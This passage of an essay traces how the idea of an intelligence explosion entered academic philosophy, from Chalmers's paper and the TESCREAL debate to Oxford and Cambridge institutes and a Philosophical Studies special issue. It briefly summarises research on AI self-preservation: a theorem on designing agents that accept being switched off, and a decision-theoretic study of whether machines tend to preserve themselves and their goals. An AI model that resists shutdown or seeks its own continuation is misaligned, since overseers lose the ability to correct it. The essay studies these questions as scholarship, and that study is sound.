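Much in Chalmers's paper fits this description. He first met the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website, and his paper began as a talk at a Singularity Summit. In the introduction he promises a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty, then warns of an end to the human race, the same pairing of utopia and apocalypse that Gebru and Torres describe. The link to the companies is also real. Shane Legg, who had been Hutter's doctoral student, co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and its founders met Peter Thiel, one of its first investors, through that year's Singularity Summit.

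The preoccupation with IQ fits less well. The version of Chalmers's argument that does not use the concept of intelligence makes no assumption about whether people differ in a single quality called intelligence, or whether people should be bred for it.

An idea's origin also doesn't settle whether it is true. Gebru and Torres were mainly explaining why people are trying to build AGI, and their explanation could be entirely correct even if Chalmers's premises are true. Someone who accepts their history would still have to decide whether smarter machines would design even smarter ones.

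One of Gebru and Torres's arguments bears on Chalmers's proposals, though. They hold that nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, because there is no specification to test it against, and they recommend building systems with a well-defined purpose. Chalmers's cautious intelligence explosion depends on people studying each generation before they allow the next. If Gebru and Torres are right, that study could not establish that it was safe to continue. A defender of Chalmers might reply that people can learn a lot about a general system without a complete specification, as an employer learns about a candidate in an interview. But an employer already knows a great deal about human beings, and we would know much less about the machines.

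In the most detailed reply to Torres, *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan agreed that the label picks out assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share even when they disagree. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compared this to American Republicans and Democrats both taking liberal democracy for granted. In Brennan's view, the mistake is to treat everyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all of them. Many effective altruists worry about advanced AI without being transhumanists.

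Brennan's list helps show how much futurism Chalmers's argument needs. The argument assumes that human minds have no unique quality that machines cannot match, a view with a long history in academic philosophy, independent of Silicon Valley. It also implies that the world could change a great deal, though over centuries. It does not require that people colonise space or want to do so.

Brennan also suggested that Torres may really be objecting to analytic moral philosophy, which tends to follow repugnant thought experiments to their conclusions. Most ethicists ignore those conclusions outside the classroom, whereas effective altruists sometimes act on them. If that is right, philosophers not only took up the futurists' idea of an intelligence explosion but also gave some futurists a way of arguing about what to do.

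James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh were harsher. They called the bundle a conspiracy theory that lumps together a complicated set of views, and they wanted a left-wing futurism that would correct the faults of these philosophies. They were still making this case in 2025 on the Bungacast episode *Are we living in fast times*. Calling the bundle a conspiracy theory seems unfair, since the connections Gebru and Torres point to are mostly public, and nobody disputes that Bostrom and Yudkowsky fit several of the labels. The complaint about lumping is stronger and much the same as Brennan's.

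### Later routes into philosophy

A number of philosophers eventually took up the risks of advanced AI, but most did not come to the subject through the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Oxford was one important route. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute belonged to the university's Faculty of Philosophy from 2005, and the Global Priorities Institute, directed by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, followed in 2017. Thorstad wrote his critique of the singularity hypothesis while a fellow at the Global Priorities Institute.

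The philosophy faculty froze the Future of Humanity Institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed in April 2024. The Global Priorities Institute closed in 2025. The Future of Humanity Institute's troubles suggest that the subject's standing within the faculty was never very secure, though the closure followed years of administrative friction and so was not a judgment on Bostrom's ideas.

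The philosopher Huw Price co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 with the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Price says he became interested after sharing a taxi in Copenhagen in 2011 with Tallinn, who thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from cancer or heart disease. The taxi ride took place between Chalmers's paper and the symposium, and it shows that an academic's interest sometimes had little to do with the academic literature.

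In January 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, began a seven-month fellowship that paid academic philosophers to work on AI safety. One of the fellows, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, then edited a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on the subject with the center's director, Dan Hendrycks. *Philosophical Studies* is a leading journal in analytic philosophy and has a higher standing in the profession than the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. If Muehlhauser's prediction of a move into the mainstream came true, it did so with this issue, more than a decade late.

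Thorstad's critique appeared in the issue, but much of the rest was about how machines would behave rather than whether there would be an intelligence explosion. Elliott Thornley proved theorems about the problem of designing a useful agent that lets people switch it off but doesn't try to make them do so. J. Dmitri Gallow examined the claim that almost any goal gives a machine the same intermediate goals, such as survival and self-improvement. He used decision theory to study what an agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random. He found some tendency to preserve its desires, leave less to chance and keep options open, but no general tendency towards the other intermediate goals on Bostrom's list, including self-improvement.

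Gallow's result weakens Muehlhauser and Salamon's case that machines will usually want to improve themselves. Although Gallow was not writing about Chalmers's argument, this strengthens Chalmers's worry that machines might not bother to build successors.

The funding of these projects supports Gebru and Torres's view. Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, made large grants to both Oxford institutes and to the Center for AI Safety, including one for the fellowship. Moskovitz and Tallinn are on Gebru and Torres's list of wealthy supporters. But the grants also paid for criticism. Thorstad wrote much of his paper, the longest attack on the singularity hypothesis by a philosopher, at an institute that effective altruists had helped to fund.

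### Influence and coincidence

Interest in the intelligence explosion has risen sharply since 2010, but AI systems have also become much more capable, so it is easy to credit philosophers with a change that would have happened anyway. Hutter described the same difficulty in 2012, noting that enthusiasm for the singularity and the belief that human-level machines were near had grown together, and that it was hard to tell which had caused which.

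The dates give some evidence that the philosophical revival started with the donors and institutes around effective altruism, and that advances in AI then made it much larger. Little work on the argument appeared soon after 2012, which suggests that the symposium did not draw philosophers to the subject. Recent advances in AI do not seem to be the whole explanation either, because the work apparently began before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Thorstad's working paper came out that year, and the fellowship began only weeks after the release, so its organisers must have planned it earlier.

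It also helps to ask what each later development took from Chalmers that it could not have found elsewhere.

| Development | What it owes to Chalmers's paper | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) | Little; Bostrom had written on the subject since 1998 | Bostrom's own earlier work, and discussion with Yudkowsky and Hanson |
| Thorstad's critique (2022) | A great deal; the proportionality thesis is one of its main targets | A post at the Global Priorities Institute |
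| The *Philosophical Studies* issue | Something, through Thorstad | Bostrom's book, the fellowship, and advances in AI |
| Economic models of research by AI | Little; the equations come from Jones | Data on AI progress, and Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's work on returns |
| AI companies' talk of self-improvement | Nothing that they needed | Systems that write most of a company's code |

The last row is the hardest to assess, because the heads of AI companies now use the futurists' own word. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of DeepMind as saying that we are "standing in the foothills of the singularity". Axios defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, which is close to the sense Chalmers chose and has little to do with Kurzweil's curves. Chalmers may have helped to fix that meaning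 among philosophers. But the same idea appears in Good's paragraph, Vinge's paper and Yudkowsky's essay, and people who watch their own systems do AI research every day could reach it without a philosopher's help.
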